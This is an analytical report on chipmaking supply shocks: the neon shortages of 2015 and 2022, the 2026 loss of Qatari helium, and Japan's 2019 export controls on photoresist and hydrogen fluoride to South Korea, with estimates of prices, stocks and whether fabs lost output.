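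Estimates of the price rise differ widely because suppliers sell most neon under confidential long-term contracts. Fukuda reports that the price of a 6,000-litre bottle rose from about $1,000 to $6,000. JRC cites a twentyfold rise between 2013 and 2015, and gasworld's *Another volatile year for rare gases* (2016) gives a maximum of 100-fold. Yet in customs data, which also include krypton and xenon, the average value of Ukraine's rare gas exports only tripled, from $52 to $174 per cubic metre. The highest figures are probably spot prices paid by buyers without contracts.

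Cymer had about 2,500 lasers in more than 150 fabs. Within several weeks it gave their owners temporary settings that cut gas use by about 30% but reduced efficiency somewhat. By July 2015 it was testing better software on more than 40 machines in a dozen fabs. Such tests normally take six to nine months on a few machines, but Cymer released the software to all chipmakers in early September. It cut neon use by 50%. Laser Focus World's *Cymer second-generation lithography lasers reduce neon consumption* (2015) describes a further version, announced that December, with promised neon savings of up to 75%.

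Cacouris and Rausa expected Cymer's measures to save more than 70 million litres of neon a year, nearly the whole shortfall. This is a seller's estimate of its own product, but Gigaphoton, the other large laser maker, achieved similar reductions. In August 2014 it had announced a function that halved neon use in its most advanced deep ultraviolet lasers. It also offered to help customers qualify a new gas supplier in as little as one month instead of the usual six to twelve.

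Gasworld reports that new production in early 2016, mostly in China, added about 20% to world supply, while the laser software reduced demand by about 20%. Applying these changes to Fukuda's 2015 figures turns a shortfall of 75 million litres into a surplus of about 100 million. Gasworld also reports that prices had returned to their old level by the end of 2016. Mizoguchi, Yashiro and colleagues (2017), at Gigaphoton, agreed that the price had fallen but put it above the level of two years earlier. The worst of the shortage was over within about two and a half years of the first supply cuts.

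The rapid recovery left buyers exposed to a second shock. Fukuda had warned that using less neon might lead companies to postpone or cancel new neon plants. The German company Linde planned a $250 million plant in Texas with a capacity of 40 million litres a year, according to SPIE's *Noble gases and the shock of war*. DeCarlo and Goodman could not establish what had happened to that investment by 2022, when American chipmakers still relied almost entirely on Ukraine for neon.

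### The second shortage, 2022

Neon was already scarce when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. China had closed steel mills in late 2021, partly to reduce pollution before the Winter Olympics, and neon prices reportedly tripled. By 11 March the two main Ukrainian suppliers, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, had stopped production. Together they had made 45 to 54% of the world's semiconductor-grade neon, according to TechCentral's *Neon gas crisis threatens world’s chip supplies* (2022). Russian steelworks that had sent crude neon to Ukraine reportedly released it into the air because they had nowhere to store it.

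The share is approximate. It rests on an estimate by the consultancy Techcet that chipmakers used 540 tonnes of neon (about 600 million litres) in 2021. JRC cites a German government estimate equivalent to only 360 million litres of pure neon for all users in 2017, and the industry is unlikely to have grown so fast in four years.

The table shows how prices changed during both shortages. The Ukrainian figures come from DeCarlo and Goodman and overstate the price of neon because they include krypton and xenon, which cost more. The Chinese figures are for industrial-grade gas and come from Che, in *War in Ukraine inflates price of neon for chip-making*. The South Korean figures are customs data from *Semiconductor “cold wave” and the impact of localization in South Korea*, an article on a gas vendor's website, and are converted here from dollars per tonne.

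| Date | Price per cubic metre | Type of sale |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $52 | Ukrainian rare gas exports |
| 2015 | $174 | Ukrainian rare gas exports |
| 2017 | $67 | Ukrainian rare gas exports |
| 2021 | $228 | Ukrainian rare gas exports |
| 24 February 2022 | $290 | Chinese wholesale |
| Mid-March 2022 | $2,500 | Chinese wholesale |
| June 2022 | $2,600 | South Korean imports |
| 2023 | $48 | South Korean imports |

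Even the peak price was affordable for chipmakers. If they had bought all 540 tonnes at the June 2022 price, they would have paid about $1.6 billion, or 0.3% of the $556 billion of chips sold in 2021.

Getting enough gas was a bigger worry. Chipmaking accounts for about three quarters of neon demand, so fabs had few other users to outbid. If half the world's neon had disappeared and fabs had bought all the rest, they would still have had only two thirds of what they used before. New capacity takes one to three years to add, according to gasworld, and DeCarlo and Goodman put qualification at 3 to 18 months. Estimates of chipmakers' stocks ranged from one to twelve months. A fab with three months' stock that lost half its deliveries could have run for six months, less than the minimum of one year needed to add capacity.

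The warnings of early 2022 were therefore reasonable. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Crisis in Ukraine Spells More Trouble for Semiconductor Supply* said that without neon "chip production comes to an abrupt halt". In April, Jones predicted that the lack of neon would prolong the chip shortage that began during the pandemic. JRC expected the effects to spread to manufacturers that buy chips.

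Chipmakers were more optimistic, and they turned out to be right. Some had found suppliers outside Ukraine after 2014. ETCentric's *Pandemic Prepared Chipmakers for New Scarcity Due to War* reports that TSMC arranged alternative supplies as Russian troops gathered at the border, and that the German chipmaker Infineon had increased its stocks. ChannelNews' *Shortages Helped Chipmakers Stockpile For Ukraine War* estimated that the supply chain already held enough neon to last the whole industry six months.

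South Korea also had a new domestic source of neon when the war began. Aju Daily reports that the steelmaker Posco started production in January 2022 at a plant designed to meet about 16% of the country's demand. By October, SK hynix, one of the two large Korean memory makers, was getting 40% of its neon from domestic production, and it aimed for 100% by 2024. The new supply arrived much faster than the one to three years that gasworld gives for new capacity, because Posco had started the project before the war.

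Recycling came too late to help in either shock. In April 2024, SK hynix and the Korean gas company TEMC announced a system that collects used laser gas and purifies the neon for reuse. *SK Hynix, TEMC Develop Groundbreaking Technology to Recycle Neon Gas in Chipmaking* (Leo, 2024) reports a recovery rate of 72.7% and a target of 77%. If the rate covers all the neon SK hynix uses, each litre of fresh neon now supports 3.7 times as many wafers as without recycling. Samsung planned to start recovering neon in 2025, according to Futu's *Major Korean semiconductor manufacturers have successively launched neon gas recycling programs*.

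### Whether fabs lost output

The accounts written after each shortage describe higher costs and a lot of extra work, but no lost wafers. Cacouris and Rausa write that chipmakers and Cymer avoided a potential disruption in 2015. SPIE's review, a year after the invasion, covers prices and the search for new suppliers but mentions no fab that stopped or slowed down. A small loss could have gone unreported, but a large one would have been hard to hide in 2022, when car makers and electronics companies were watching chip deliveries closely.

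The 2022 shortage is a poor test of how long fabs could have run without Ukrainian neon, because demand for chips weakened later that year. Fabs that make fewer wafers need less neon, so their stocks last longer. The article on South Korean imports attributes the 2023 price collapse to both the slump in chip demand and local production, and notes that neon imports fell to their lowest level in eight years.

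The months before the slump are more informative because fabs were busy when the Ukrainian plants closed. Wafer shipments in the first quarter of 2022 were 10% higher than a year earlier. Fabs apparently kept running until the middle of the year after losing the source of about half their neon, but stocks alone could explain that. Whether they could have kept up full production through 2023 is unknown.

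The 2015 shortage is better evidence that chipmakers can adapt, since neon savings nearly matched the shortfall within months. But the shortfall was only 16%, and lasers were wasting most of their neon at the time. Fabs that have already made those savings have less to cut in another shortage.

### Present supply

China is probably now the largest supplier of purified neon. Producers do not publish their output, so China's exact share is uncertain, but even before the war the country had 52% of the world's neon purification plants and 43% of the plants that produce the crude mixture. Roussilhe and colleagues find that the main production sites are now at Chinese steelworks.

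Ukraine's two large neon producers have not recovered their former position. Russian forces captured the Ingas plant in Mariupol in 2022, and PolicyRisk's *Ingas Mariupol Plant* reports that the company has restarted some production elsewhere in Ukraine. Ukrainian authorities prosecuted Cryoin over its trade with a Russian partner. *Shrouded in Neon*, OSINT for Ukraine's investigation of that trade, found that the business had moved to Romania and resumed production. In November 2025, a Ukrainian state agency was looking for a manager for Cryoin's seized plant near Odesa, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *ARMA is looking for a receiver for the arrested neon producer Cryoin*.

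SPIE's review forecast that demand for these specialty gases would grow by 30% over four years, or about 7% a year, slightly faster than total fab capacity. Neon supply could probably keep up for some time without more steelmaking, because some existing steelworks could add equipment to recover it. In the European Union, for example, JRC calculates that 40% of steel capacity at works with large oxygen plants had no rare gas recovery in 2022. Steelworks owners would invest in recovery only if they expected several years of high prices, and prices collapsed soon after both shortages. Chipmakers that do not recycle neon therefore remain exposed to decisions about Chinese steel, such as the mill closures of 2021.

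## Helium: the loss of Qatari supply in 2026

In March 2026, war stopped helium production in Qatar and removed about a third of the world's supply. Most of that supply was still unavailable in November. But no fab is documented to have cut output or opened late because it lacked helium. Chipmakers use perhaps 15% of the world's helium, gas suppliers serve them ahead of most other customers, and Asian buyers quickly turned to the United States.

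### What helium does in a fab

Helium is hardest to replace in cooling wafers during etching. The plasma heats the wafer, and uneven temperatures make the etch uneven. The wafer sits on a cooled plate, but the two surfaces touch only at scattered points, and little heat crosses the near-vacuum between them. The machine therefore feeds helium, which conducts heat very well, into the gap. *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Jong-hwan Lee, a Korean professor of semiconductor devices, who sees no viable replacement in current processes.

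Fabs also use helium as a carrier gas, which brings the vapour of a reacting chemical into a deposition chamber without reacting itself. To find leaks, technicians spray helium around the outside of a vacuum chamber, because its atoms are small enough to pass through very fine gaps. A detector connected to the inside picks up any helium that gets through.

Another inert gas can sometimes replace helium as a carrier gas. Goodin (2026), in *Helium and Rare Gases*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary, notes that helium and the rare gases can replace one another where a user only needs an inert atmosphere. A fab would still have to test the changed process. For cooling, hydrogen conducts heat better than helium but is flammable and reactive. Neon is inert but conducts heat only about a third as well as helium.

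Supply is a bigger obstacle than price to replacing helium with neon in chipmaking. Chipmaking uses 10 to 15% of the world's helium, according to Krugel's *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (2026). The upper figure is about 25 million cubic metres a year, roughly 30 times the world's neon output. South Korea imported neon at $48 per cubic metre in 2023, and Goodin puts the base price of helium at about $12, so a physicist's guess that neon might cost 10,000 times as much as helium, quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), looks far too high.

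### Why supply follows natural gas

Helium occurs in small amounts in some natural gas fields. Qatar sends gas from the world's largest field to Ras Laffan, an industrial complex that cools it into liquefied natural gas (LNG) for export. Methane, the main component, becomes liquid at −162 °C, but helium stays a gas down to −269 °C. The plant can therefore draw off the helium and purify it, but only while it is producing LNG.

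Helium is worth very little compared with LNG. Qatar Financial Centre's *Helium under pressure* estimates that the damaged part of Ras Laffan would have earned about $20 billion a year. The same damage reduces Qatar's helium output by 310 million cubic feet (8.6 million cubic metres) a year. At the 2025 base price, that helium is worth about $100 million, or 0.5% of the lost revenue. Even if chipmakers offered several times the normal price, the extra income would give Qatar little reason to restart an LNG plant in wartime.

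Helium is harder to stockpile than most process materials. Producers ship it as a liquid in insulated containers, and Chan reports that these containers can hold it for 35 to 48 days. After that, the liquid warms, turns into gas and escapes through pressure valves. The containers cost about $1 million each, and about 200 of them were stuck in the Middle East in March.

Helium keeps much longer as a compressed gas than as a liquid but takes up far more space, so the largest stores are underground. Goodin lists three places in Texas where companies keep helium in caverns, and *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain*, a Reuters report published by Zawya, mentions a cavern that Air Liquide owns in Europe. The American government once had a large reserve too, but it completed the sale of the federal helium system to the gas company Messer in 2024, as St. John (2026)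 reports in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*.

### From the first strikes to December 2026

Goodin estimates that Qatar produced 63 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, out of about 190 million worldwide. The United States produced 81 million, Russia 18 million and Algeria 11 million. Edison Group's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock* puts supply at the start of 2026 at about 184 million cubic metres, above demand of 170 million.

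The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. On 2 March, after Iranian drone attacks, Qatar's state energy company stopped producing LNG and helium at Ras Laffan. Two days later it declared force majeure, which suspends a supplier's contracts because of events beyond its control. The shutdown removed 5.2 million cubic metres of helium a month from world supply, according to an estimate reported by Reuters. Further strikes on 18 and 19 March cut Qatar's LNG capacity by 17% and its annual helium exports by 14%, and caused damage that would take years to repair.

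Customers in Asia did not lose supply immediately, because containers filled before the war took several weeks to reach them. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant quoted in many of the news reports, expected the first few months to be the worst, while suppliers repositioned containers and arranged other sources.

The other obstacle was shipping, because Qatar's exports leave through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had effectively closed. MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026) reports that Iran lifted its blockade in mid-June, after the two sides extended an April ceasefire, but declared the strait shut again on 20 June. Four Qatari LNG tankers still entered it two days later. On 7 July an attack hit a Qatari tanker in the strait. Qatar's next LNG shipment did not pass through until late July, according to The National's *Qatar sends first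 LNG shipment through Strait of Hormuz since tanker attack* (2026).

LNG traffic through Hormuz then improved. Offshore Engineer's *LNG Flows Through Hormuz Hit Seven-Month High* (2026) counted 21 LNG cargoes leaving in September, and The Shipping Tribune's *LNG Traffic Through Hormuz Hits Highest Level Since Iran War Began* reported a new high in November. A standard tanker carries about 75,000 tonnes, so Ras Laffan's full capacity of 77 million tonnes a year would fill about 85 tankers a month, roughly four times September's traffic. If helium production recovered in step with LNG, the world was still missing about a quarter of its helium in September. This estimate is rough because helium travels in separate containers on other ships. On 6 November Marketplace still put the loss at about 30%.

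Two other producers restricted exports in the meantime. Russia imposed temporary controls in April, and China banned helium exports on 10 July (Hsiao 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*). Russia's controls matter more for world supply because China produces only 3 million cubic metres a year.

On 5 December Saad al-Kaabi, Qatar's energy minister and the head of QatarEnergy, gave an update on repairs. Varghese (2026), in *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27*, reports that the two damaged LNG trains (liquefaction lines) should return between the middle and end of 2029. Force majeure on those two will last until then, while QatarEnergy will extend its other declarations periodically, depending on conditions in the strait. The first train of the new North Field East project should start in the first half of 2027. That train could also add helium if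 QatarEnergy recovers it from the gas.

Edison Group's figures suggest that most of the shortage comes from plants that QatarEnergy could run if ships could pass safely. The damaged trains account for 8.6 million cubic metres of helium a year, less than the surplus of 14 million at the start of 2026. If the rest of Ras Laffan were running and exporting normally, the world would have about 175 million cubic metres to meet demand of 170 million. Edison nevertheless argues that the destruction of infrastructure is what makes this shortage more dangerous than earlier ones. Kornbluth thought that production would take at least five weeks to restart even after an early ceasefire, and months to return to full capacity.

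### Prices

Kornbluth said in March that spot prices had doubled, while another analyst in the Reuters report put the rise at 50%. Spot sales normally make up only about 2% of the market. Most buyers have long-term contracts, whose prices rose less. Messer raised one American university's price by about 14% early in the war, according to Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* (2026). *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the increase applies to all the company's helium products in Japan from July.

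These increases are small compared with those for neon in 2022, when the Chinese wholesale price rose almost ninefold in three weeks. Helium suppliers relied more on rationing, so prices alone understate the shortage.

Chipmakers could have paid much more for helium. In past shortages it has sold for over $2,000 per thousand cubic feet, or about $72 per cubic metre, six times the 2025 base price. At $72, the 25 million cubic metres that chipmakers use in a year would cost $1.8 billion. That is 0.3% of the value of chips sold in 2021, and a smaller share of today's sales.

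### Which countries depended on Qatar

Taiwan appears to have been the most exposed of the large chipmaking countries. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, found that Taiwanese chipmakers got nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

That figure probably also includes neon, krypton and xenon, which customs agencies generally record with helium under the heading "rare gases, other than argon". Customs data also cover a whole country's imports, including those for hospitals and laboratories. Qatar's exports in this category are presumably almost all helium, so it probably supplied at least 88% of Taiwan's helium.

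The increase from 46% is harder to interpret. Neon, krypton and xenon were expensive in 2021. If the shares measure value, those high prices would have made Qatar's share look small that year, and it would have grown as the prices fell even if Taiwan kept buying the same amount of Qatari helium. If the shares measure volume, most of the increase must be real, because countries import far more helium than the other three gases.

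South Korea bought about 65% of its helium from Qatar, according to a Fitch Ratings report that Chan cites. China also bought more than half of its helium there. Japan had more varied sources, at least through its largest supplier, Iwatani, which also buys American helium and keeps stocks in both Japan and the United States. American chipmakers were in the safest position, since the United States exported 38 million cubic metres in 2025 and imported only 8 million. Europe had fewer options because it bans Russian helium, and Euronews' *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze* (2026) describes the continent as scrambling for the remaining supply.

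Taiwan buys about a third of its LNG from Qatar, so the war also threatened its electricity supply. If a power shortage had slowed a Taiwanese fab, the war would have caused the slowdown, but not through a lack of helium.

### Who gave up helium

Suppliers ranked their customers by priority. Kornbluth expected MRI scanners and rockets to receive all the helium they needed and chipmakers about 95%, with deeper cuts for welding, diving and party balloons. Research laboratories were also low on the list. Physics Today reports that some had their allocations halved, and the gas company Linde told an imaging centre in Boston that it could supply no liquid helium for the time being. In Japan, laboratories without equipment to recover helium increasingly had to shut down instruments.

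Kornbluth's ranking is consistent with the size of the loss. Without Qatar's 63 million cubic metres, the 184 million available at the start of the year falls to 121 million, 49 million (29%) short of demand. If suppliers follow Kornbluth's percentages, users outside chipmaking, MRI and aerospace would get 54% of their usual amount, close to the halved allocations that laboratories reported. This estimate assumes that chipmaking accounts for 15% of demand and that MRI and aerospace have the same shares worldwide as in the United States, 15% and 9%.

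The table shows how much helium some larger changes would free in a year. It uses American shares for lifting, welding and diving, because Goodin gives no worldwide breakdown.

| Change | Helium freed (million cubic metres) | Share of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| No helium for balloons and other lifting | 29 | 59% |
| No helium for welding or diving | 22 | 45% |
| Fabs recycle half their helium | 13 | 26% |
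| Fabs recycle all their helium | 26 | 52% |

The first two changes together would cover the whole shortfall, and other gases can replace helium in some of these uses. Goodin lists hydrogen for some lifting uses, argon for welding, and both for diving. The saving would probably be smaller, since Asia has more of the world's chipmaking than the United States and may use less of its helium for balloons. Russian export controls could also widen the shortfall. If they stopped all exports, it could grow by up to 18 million cubic metres, minus Russia's own use, and ending these three uses would no longer be enough to cover it.

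Chipmaking's share may also be higher than 15%. Physics Today reports that chipmaking overtook MRI in 2025 as the largest use of helium. A higher share would change the result only slightly. To supply fabs in full, suppliers would have to cut deliveries to everyone else by 34% if chipmaking takes 15% of demand, and by 38% if it takes 25%.

Even perfect recycling by fabs would have made up only half of the world's helium loss, but each fab only had to make up its own. If suppliers had cut all customers equally, each fab would have received 71% of its normal helium and could have kept up full production by recovering 29% of what it used. At Kornbluth's figure of 95%, it would have needed to recover 5%. But a Taiwanese fab that depended on Qatar for 88% of its helium, and found no other source, would have needed to recover 88%. Redirecting helium between countries was therefore much more important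 to Taiwan than recycling.

Recycling equipment also takes time to install. Helium used for cooling leaks into the etching chamber and leaves mixed with other gases, so the fab has to separate and purify it. Goodin reports that large users in the United States seldom recycle helium, although closed-loop systems are becoming more common. SK hynix has shown that a chipmaker can recover more than 70% of its neon, but it announced that system two years after the 2022 shortage began.

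### The move to American helium

By mid-July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were each buying more helium and other rare gases from the United States than from any other country (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). The shift took four and a half months, much less time than it takes to build a plant.

Most of the replacement supply was probably existing helium redirected from other customers. American exports in 2025 were little more than half of Qatar's output, so they could not have replaced it even if every container had gone to Asia. New production helps a little. Six American helium operations opened in 2025, and the US Energy Department designated helium a critical material in October 2026, which will make more federal financing available to producers. Canada also has large helium resources, but Krugel reports that companies there want more government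 support before they develop them.

Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, warns that chipmakers are replacing their dependence on Qatar with dependence on the United States. Without Qatar's output, the United States produces about two thirds of the world's helium, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of concentration among producing countries rises from about 3,200 to 4,700.

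Much of the American helium comes from Wyoming, which produces 20% of world output according to Marketplace. Without Qatar, that share would be about 30%. If an accident stopped production there while Qatar was still cut off, the world would lose nearly as large a share of its remaining supply as it lost in March.

### Whether fabs lost output

Bateman (2026), an analyst at the research firm Omdia, wrote in an opinion article after the March strikes that fabs in Taiwan and South Korea were rationing helium. He named no fabs, gave no quantities, and described lower chip output only as a possibility. A fab might well ration helium to make its stocks last and still start as many wafers.

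The chipmakers' public statements were calmer. SK hynix said in March that there was "almost no chance" the shortage would affect it, because it had enough stock and several sources. TSMC said it did not expect a significant impact at that time. Samsung declined to discuss its helium stocks with the Associated Press, but the Korean industry association said short-term supplies were sufficient. These statements are weak evidence about the rest of the year, because they all date from the first weeks of the war, when helium shipped before the war was still arriving, and because companies have an interest in reassuring their customers.

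At the end of July, Wang found that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad production disruptions from the helium shortage. In November, Marketplace quoted a chemist who follows the helium market as saying they had not heard of any company shutting a plant. The clearest case of rationing comes from Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, which said that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted allocations.

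Stocks alone probably cannot explain why production continued. Lee thought Samsung and SK hynix had several months of inventory, while an analyst in Krugel's article said that Taiwan and South Korea kept little in reserve. If a Taiwanese fab had three months' stock and could not replace any of the 88% of its helium that came from Qatar, the stock would last 3 ÷ 0.88 = 3.4 months. If the last Qatari containers arrived in mid-April, the fab would have run out around the end of July. A fab with six months' stock could have lasted until about November. Replacement supply is the more likely explanation for most fabs, given how quickly Asia turned to American helium.

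The 2026 shortage is a better test than the neon shortage of 2022, because demand for chips stayed strong. Bateman reports that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron had already committed all their 2026 capacity for high-bandwidth memory. The companies had a strong reason to keep their machines running. Customers would have noticed a large loss of output, but a small one could have gone unreported.

There is no sign that the shortage slowed fab construction either. Qatar had already stopped production when TSMC announced its faster expansion in April and when SEMI published its third-quarter forecast of continued growth. The announcement and the forecast suggest that companies did not expect a shortage to leave their machines idle, though they don't prove that every new fab got the helium it needed.

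Further growth would not need much more helium. If chipmakers' consumption rises 6% a year from 25 million cubic metres, they will need 1.5 million more than now in the first year and about 7 million more than now by the fourth. With the strait open, the world would have about 5 million cubic metres to spare even before QatarEnergy repairs the damaged trains. If it is closed, suppliers would have to take the first year's extra helium from other users, but that is only about 1% of what the world still produces. New fabs might have more trouble getting helium than old ones, because suppliers often base allocations on past purchases. A large chipmaker could help a new fab by moving some helium from its existing ones.

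## Photoresist and hydrofluoric acid: Japan's 2019 export controls and later supply

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. Exports of one of them, hydrogen fluoride, almost stopped. Samsung and SK hynix apparently kept their fabs running on stocks and other suppliers, and within about six months a Korean company could mass-produce hydrofluoric acid pure enough to replace the Japanese product. Korea depended on Japan far more for photoresist, but the controls covered only the most advanced grade, so nobody found out how long Korean fabs could have run without the other grades.

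### What the two materials do

Photoresists for fine patterns contain polymers, along with compounds that release acid when light strikes them. The acid reacts with the surrounding polymer and changes whether the developer can dissolve it. If the acid spreads too far, the edges of the pattern blur, so the resist maker has to match the ingredients to one another and to the fab's process. Each light source also needs its own resist. The oldest lithography machines use g-line and i-line resist, deep ultraviolet machines use KrF resist or, for finer patterns, ArF resist, and EUV machines use EUV resist.

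Hydrofluoric acid is hydrogen fluoride dissolved in water. It removes silicon oxide but barely attacks the silicon underneath, which makes it useful for etching and cleaning. Fabs also etch with hydrogen fluoride gas, and chemical companies use hydrogen fluoride to make other process materials, including nitrogen trifluoride.

### Why replacements take months

The difficulty in supplying hydrogen fluoride for chipmaking lies mostly in purifying it, rather than in obtaining the ore. *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019) explains that producers make crude hydrogen fluoride by reacting the mineral fluorspar with sulfuric acid. China dominates this stage. The crude product contains traces of arsenic, phosphorus and other elements, which can change the electrical properties of silicon and ruin a chip. Japan makes less than 5% of the world's hydrogen fluoride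 but reportedly 70% of the grade used for etching. Its companies buy much of their crude hydrogen fluoride from China and purify it.

Photoresist is harder to replace because each product is a custom recipe. A fab tells a resist maker what it needs, tests samples and asks for changes to the best ones, which can take weeks or months. Reaching full production with consistent quality takes several more months. A fab that changes suppliers has to start qualification again, even if the new resist nominally has the same formula. It also cannot stockpile much resist, because the shelf life is three to six months, according to Goodman and colleagues.

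Developing an EUV photoresist takes longer than building the plant to make it. The Japanese resist maker JSR and the research centre imec formed a joint venture in Belgium in February 2016 and completed its EUV resist plant about a year later. Goodman and colleagues thought that companies such as DuPont, which had given up developing EUV resist, would need several years to restart research and begin production.

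The potential damage was large compared with the value of the trade. Each month, Korea was buying $33.6 million of the three materials from Japan and exporting $8.4 billion of chips and display parts, about 250 times as much.

### The 2019 controls

Japan announced the controls on 1 July 2019 and applied them three days later. Until then, a Japanese exporter could cover many shipments to Korea with one bulk licence. Japan said that Korea had not kept adequate track of sensitive materials. *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls*, a 2019 presentation by the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC, cites a newspaper report that Korean chipmakers had sent about 4,000 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride to their own fabs in China in 2018, out of 36,800 tonnes Korea imported from Japan. Korea saw the controls as retaliation for a court ruling that ordered Japanese companies to compensate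 wartime forced labourers.

The table shows how long exporters waited for permission. It combines CISTEC's figures with dates from Haggard and Kim (2020), in *Disrupting Supply Chains*, and from Japan's trade ministry, METI. The third material, fluorinated polyimide, is a plastic used mostly in flexible displays.

| Material | First licence | Review time | Return to bulk licences |
|---|---|---|---|
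| EUV photoresist | August 2019 | 30–40 days | December 2019, for some sales |
| Fluorinated polyimide | September 2019 | About 15 days | March 2023 |
| Hydrogen fluoride gas | August 2019 | 50–90 days | March 2023 |
| Liquid hydrogen fluoride | November 2019 | More than four months | March 2023 |

Other photoresists needed no individual licence. EUV resist made up less than 1% of its customs category by weight. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) cites a price for it of $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram. The average for all photoresist Korea bought from Japan in 2018 was $150 a kilogram.

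### How trade changed

The Japan Times (2019) reported that Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to Korea fell 84% from June to July 2019, to 479 tonnes. Korean customs recorded almost no imports from Japan in August. Taiwan increased its monthly sales to Korea from $0.4 million in June to $2.6 million in August, replacing about 40% of the lost Japanese supply by value.

Kim (2024) reports in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* that Korea bought 92% more Japanese photoresist in July 2019 than in an average month before the dispute. Purchases then fell well below normal for some months, presumably while fabs used up the extra stock. Excluding Belgian resist, Japan's share of Korean photoresist imports was 93.8% over the 18 months from July 2019, compared with 93.6% before the controls. Its share of hydrogen fluoride imports fell from 42.8% to 10.9%.

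Makioka and Zhang tried to isolate the effect of the controls from everything else that was happening to trade. They compared Japanese exports of the restricted chemicals to Korea with exports of similar chemicals, and with exports of the same chemicals to other countries. If all of these would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference that opened up after July 2019 is the effect of the controls. The study measures this difference, β, in logarithms, so the percentage effect is

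(e^β − 1) × 100

Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to Korea in the third quarter of 2019 were an estimated 96.8% lower than they would have been without the export controls (β = −3.44). To test whether this result could be due to chance, the calculation was repeated 1,000 times, each time treating an unaffected product or country as if Japan had restricted it. The estimated fall was larger than nearly all of the effects found in these tests. An earlier estimate by Makioka and Zhang put the fall at 87.9%, so the exact figure depends on the method, but both estimates show a near-total loss. Neither analysis found a clear effect on Japan's total photoresist exports to Korea.

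Makioka and Zhang found that Belgian photoresist exports to Korea rose more than tenfold by value. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests that Belgium had begun to send EUV resist instead of cheaper grades. Makioka and Zhang call this a successful substitution. Kim disagrees and has the better argument, because the Belgian supplier was a joint venture of JSR, a Japanese company, and Japan's resist exports to Belgium rose at the same time as Belgium's exports to Korea. Samsung reportedly arranged six to ten months' worth of resist this way. This protected it from Japanese licensing delays but left it dependent on JSR's technology.

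Kim also built a model to explain why Korean companies stockpiled resist but switched to other sources of acid. In the model, fear of a ban encourages companies to hold more stock, while the extra paperwork encourages them to buy from another country. Companies that get nearly everything from Japan mostly stockpile because they have few other suppliers, while those with more varied sources mostly switch. Kim estimated, partly from the number of news articles about the dispute, that the perceived risk of a ban peaked at 45% in early August 2019.

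The model matches the import figures, but it assumes that Korean companies could always buy from Japan. Kim writes that Japan never enforced any restriction. But Japan issued its first individual licence on 8 August and approved no liquid hydrogen fluoride until mid-November, so it is very unlikely that buyers chose the initial fall in imports. Kim's explanation fits the following year better. Lee, in *[One Year After Japan's Export Restrictions] No Major Damage Reported*, found that monthly imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride were still 87% below their June 2019 level, although Japan was by then granting licences.

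### Samsung's and SK hynix's output

On 10 October 2019, three months into the controls, Korea's trade ministry said it had no reports of actual damage to production. CISTEC quotes this statement to defend Japan's policy, but it is still fairly strong evidence that the controls had not damaged production, because Korea had just complained to the World Trade Organization and would have benefited from showing damage. Lee reported no major damage after a year.

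Haggard and Kim found no statistically significant change in the profitability of Korean chip companies between the third quarters of 2018 and 2019. This is weaker evidence because falling memory prices could have hidden the effect of a shortage.

Makioka and Zhang found one sign of a possible loss. The quantity of chips Korea exported fell in the fourth quarter of 2019 relative to its other exports. They call the result inconclusive because demand for memory was weak. They found no rise in the average price of Korea's chip exports, which also suggests weak demand. Samsung and SK hynix made about three quarters of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, so a shortage serious enough to cut their exports should have raised prices.

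Their results for chipmaking machines are more relevant to fab growth. They estimate that Korean imports of these machines fell by 98.6% from the Netherlands and 97.4% from Germany in the third quarter of 2019, and suggest that chipmakers stopped buying machines because they might lack the chemicals to run them. If so, the controls slowed expansion without stopping any existing fab. But memory makers had another reason to postpone purchases, since their sales had dropped by more than 30%. The estimates are also unstable, as the earlier version of the study put the declines at 54.7% and 72.6%. The fall was brief, so at most it delayed some capacity.

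The study also found a large increase in Korean exports of chipmaking machines to China, which it attributed to companies moving production there. But the increase began as soon as Japan introduced the controls. Moving production takes time to plan, so at least some of these shipments probably resulted from earlier decisions to expand the companies' Chinese fabs.

Weak demand made the shortage easier to withstand, as it did for neon in 2022. Fabs could also use existing stocks, acid from Taiwan and any extra that Korean producers could supply. A ban on all Japanese photoresist would have been much more dangerous. Samsung had reportedly asked its suppliers to hold three months' stock. A new resist needed several months of sampling and refinement, then several more to reach full production. Only 6% of Korea's imported resist came from outside Japan, so the country would probably have run short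 before replacements were ready.

### Korean acid and Japanese resist

In January 2020 the Korean government announced that Soulbrain, a Korean chemical company, could mass-produce very high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride. Samsung began using Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its process. Korea managed this quickly because it already had companies that handled the chemical, and anyone could buy the crude material. The government also promised 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) over seven years for a list of strategic products that included the three restricted materials.

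Makioka and Zhang collected the financial accounts of four Korean producers of chipmaking chemicals. The producers' combined sales were 39% higher in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018, and their investment in plant and machinery rose sharply in 2020. The figures include the companies' other products, and sales were already growing before the dispute.

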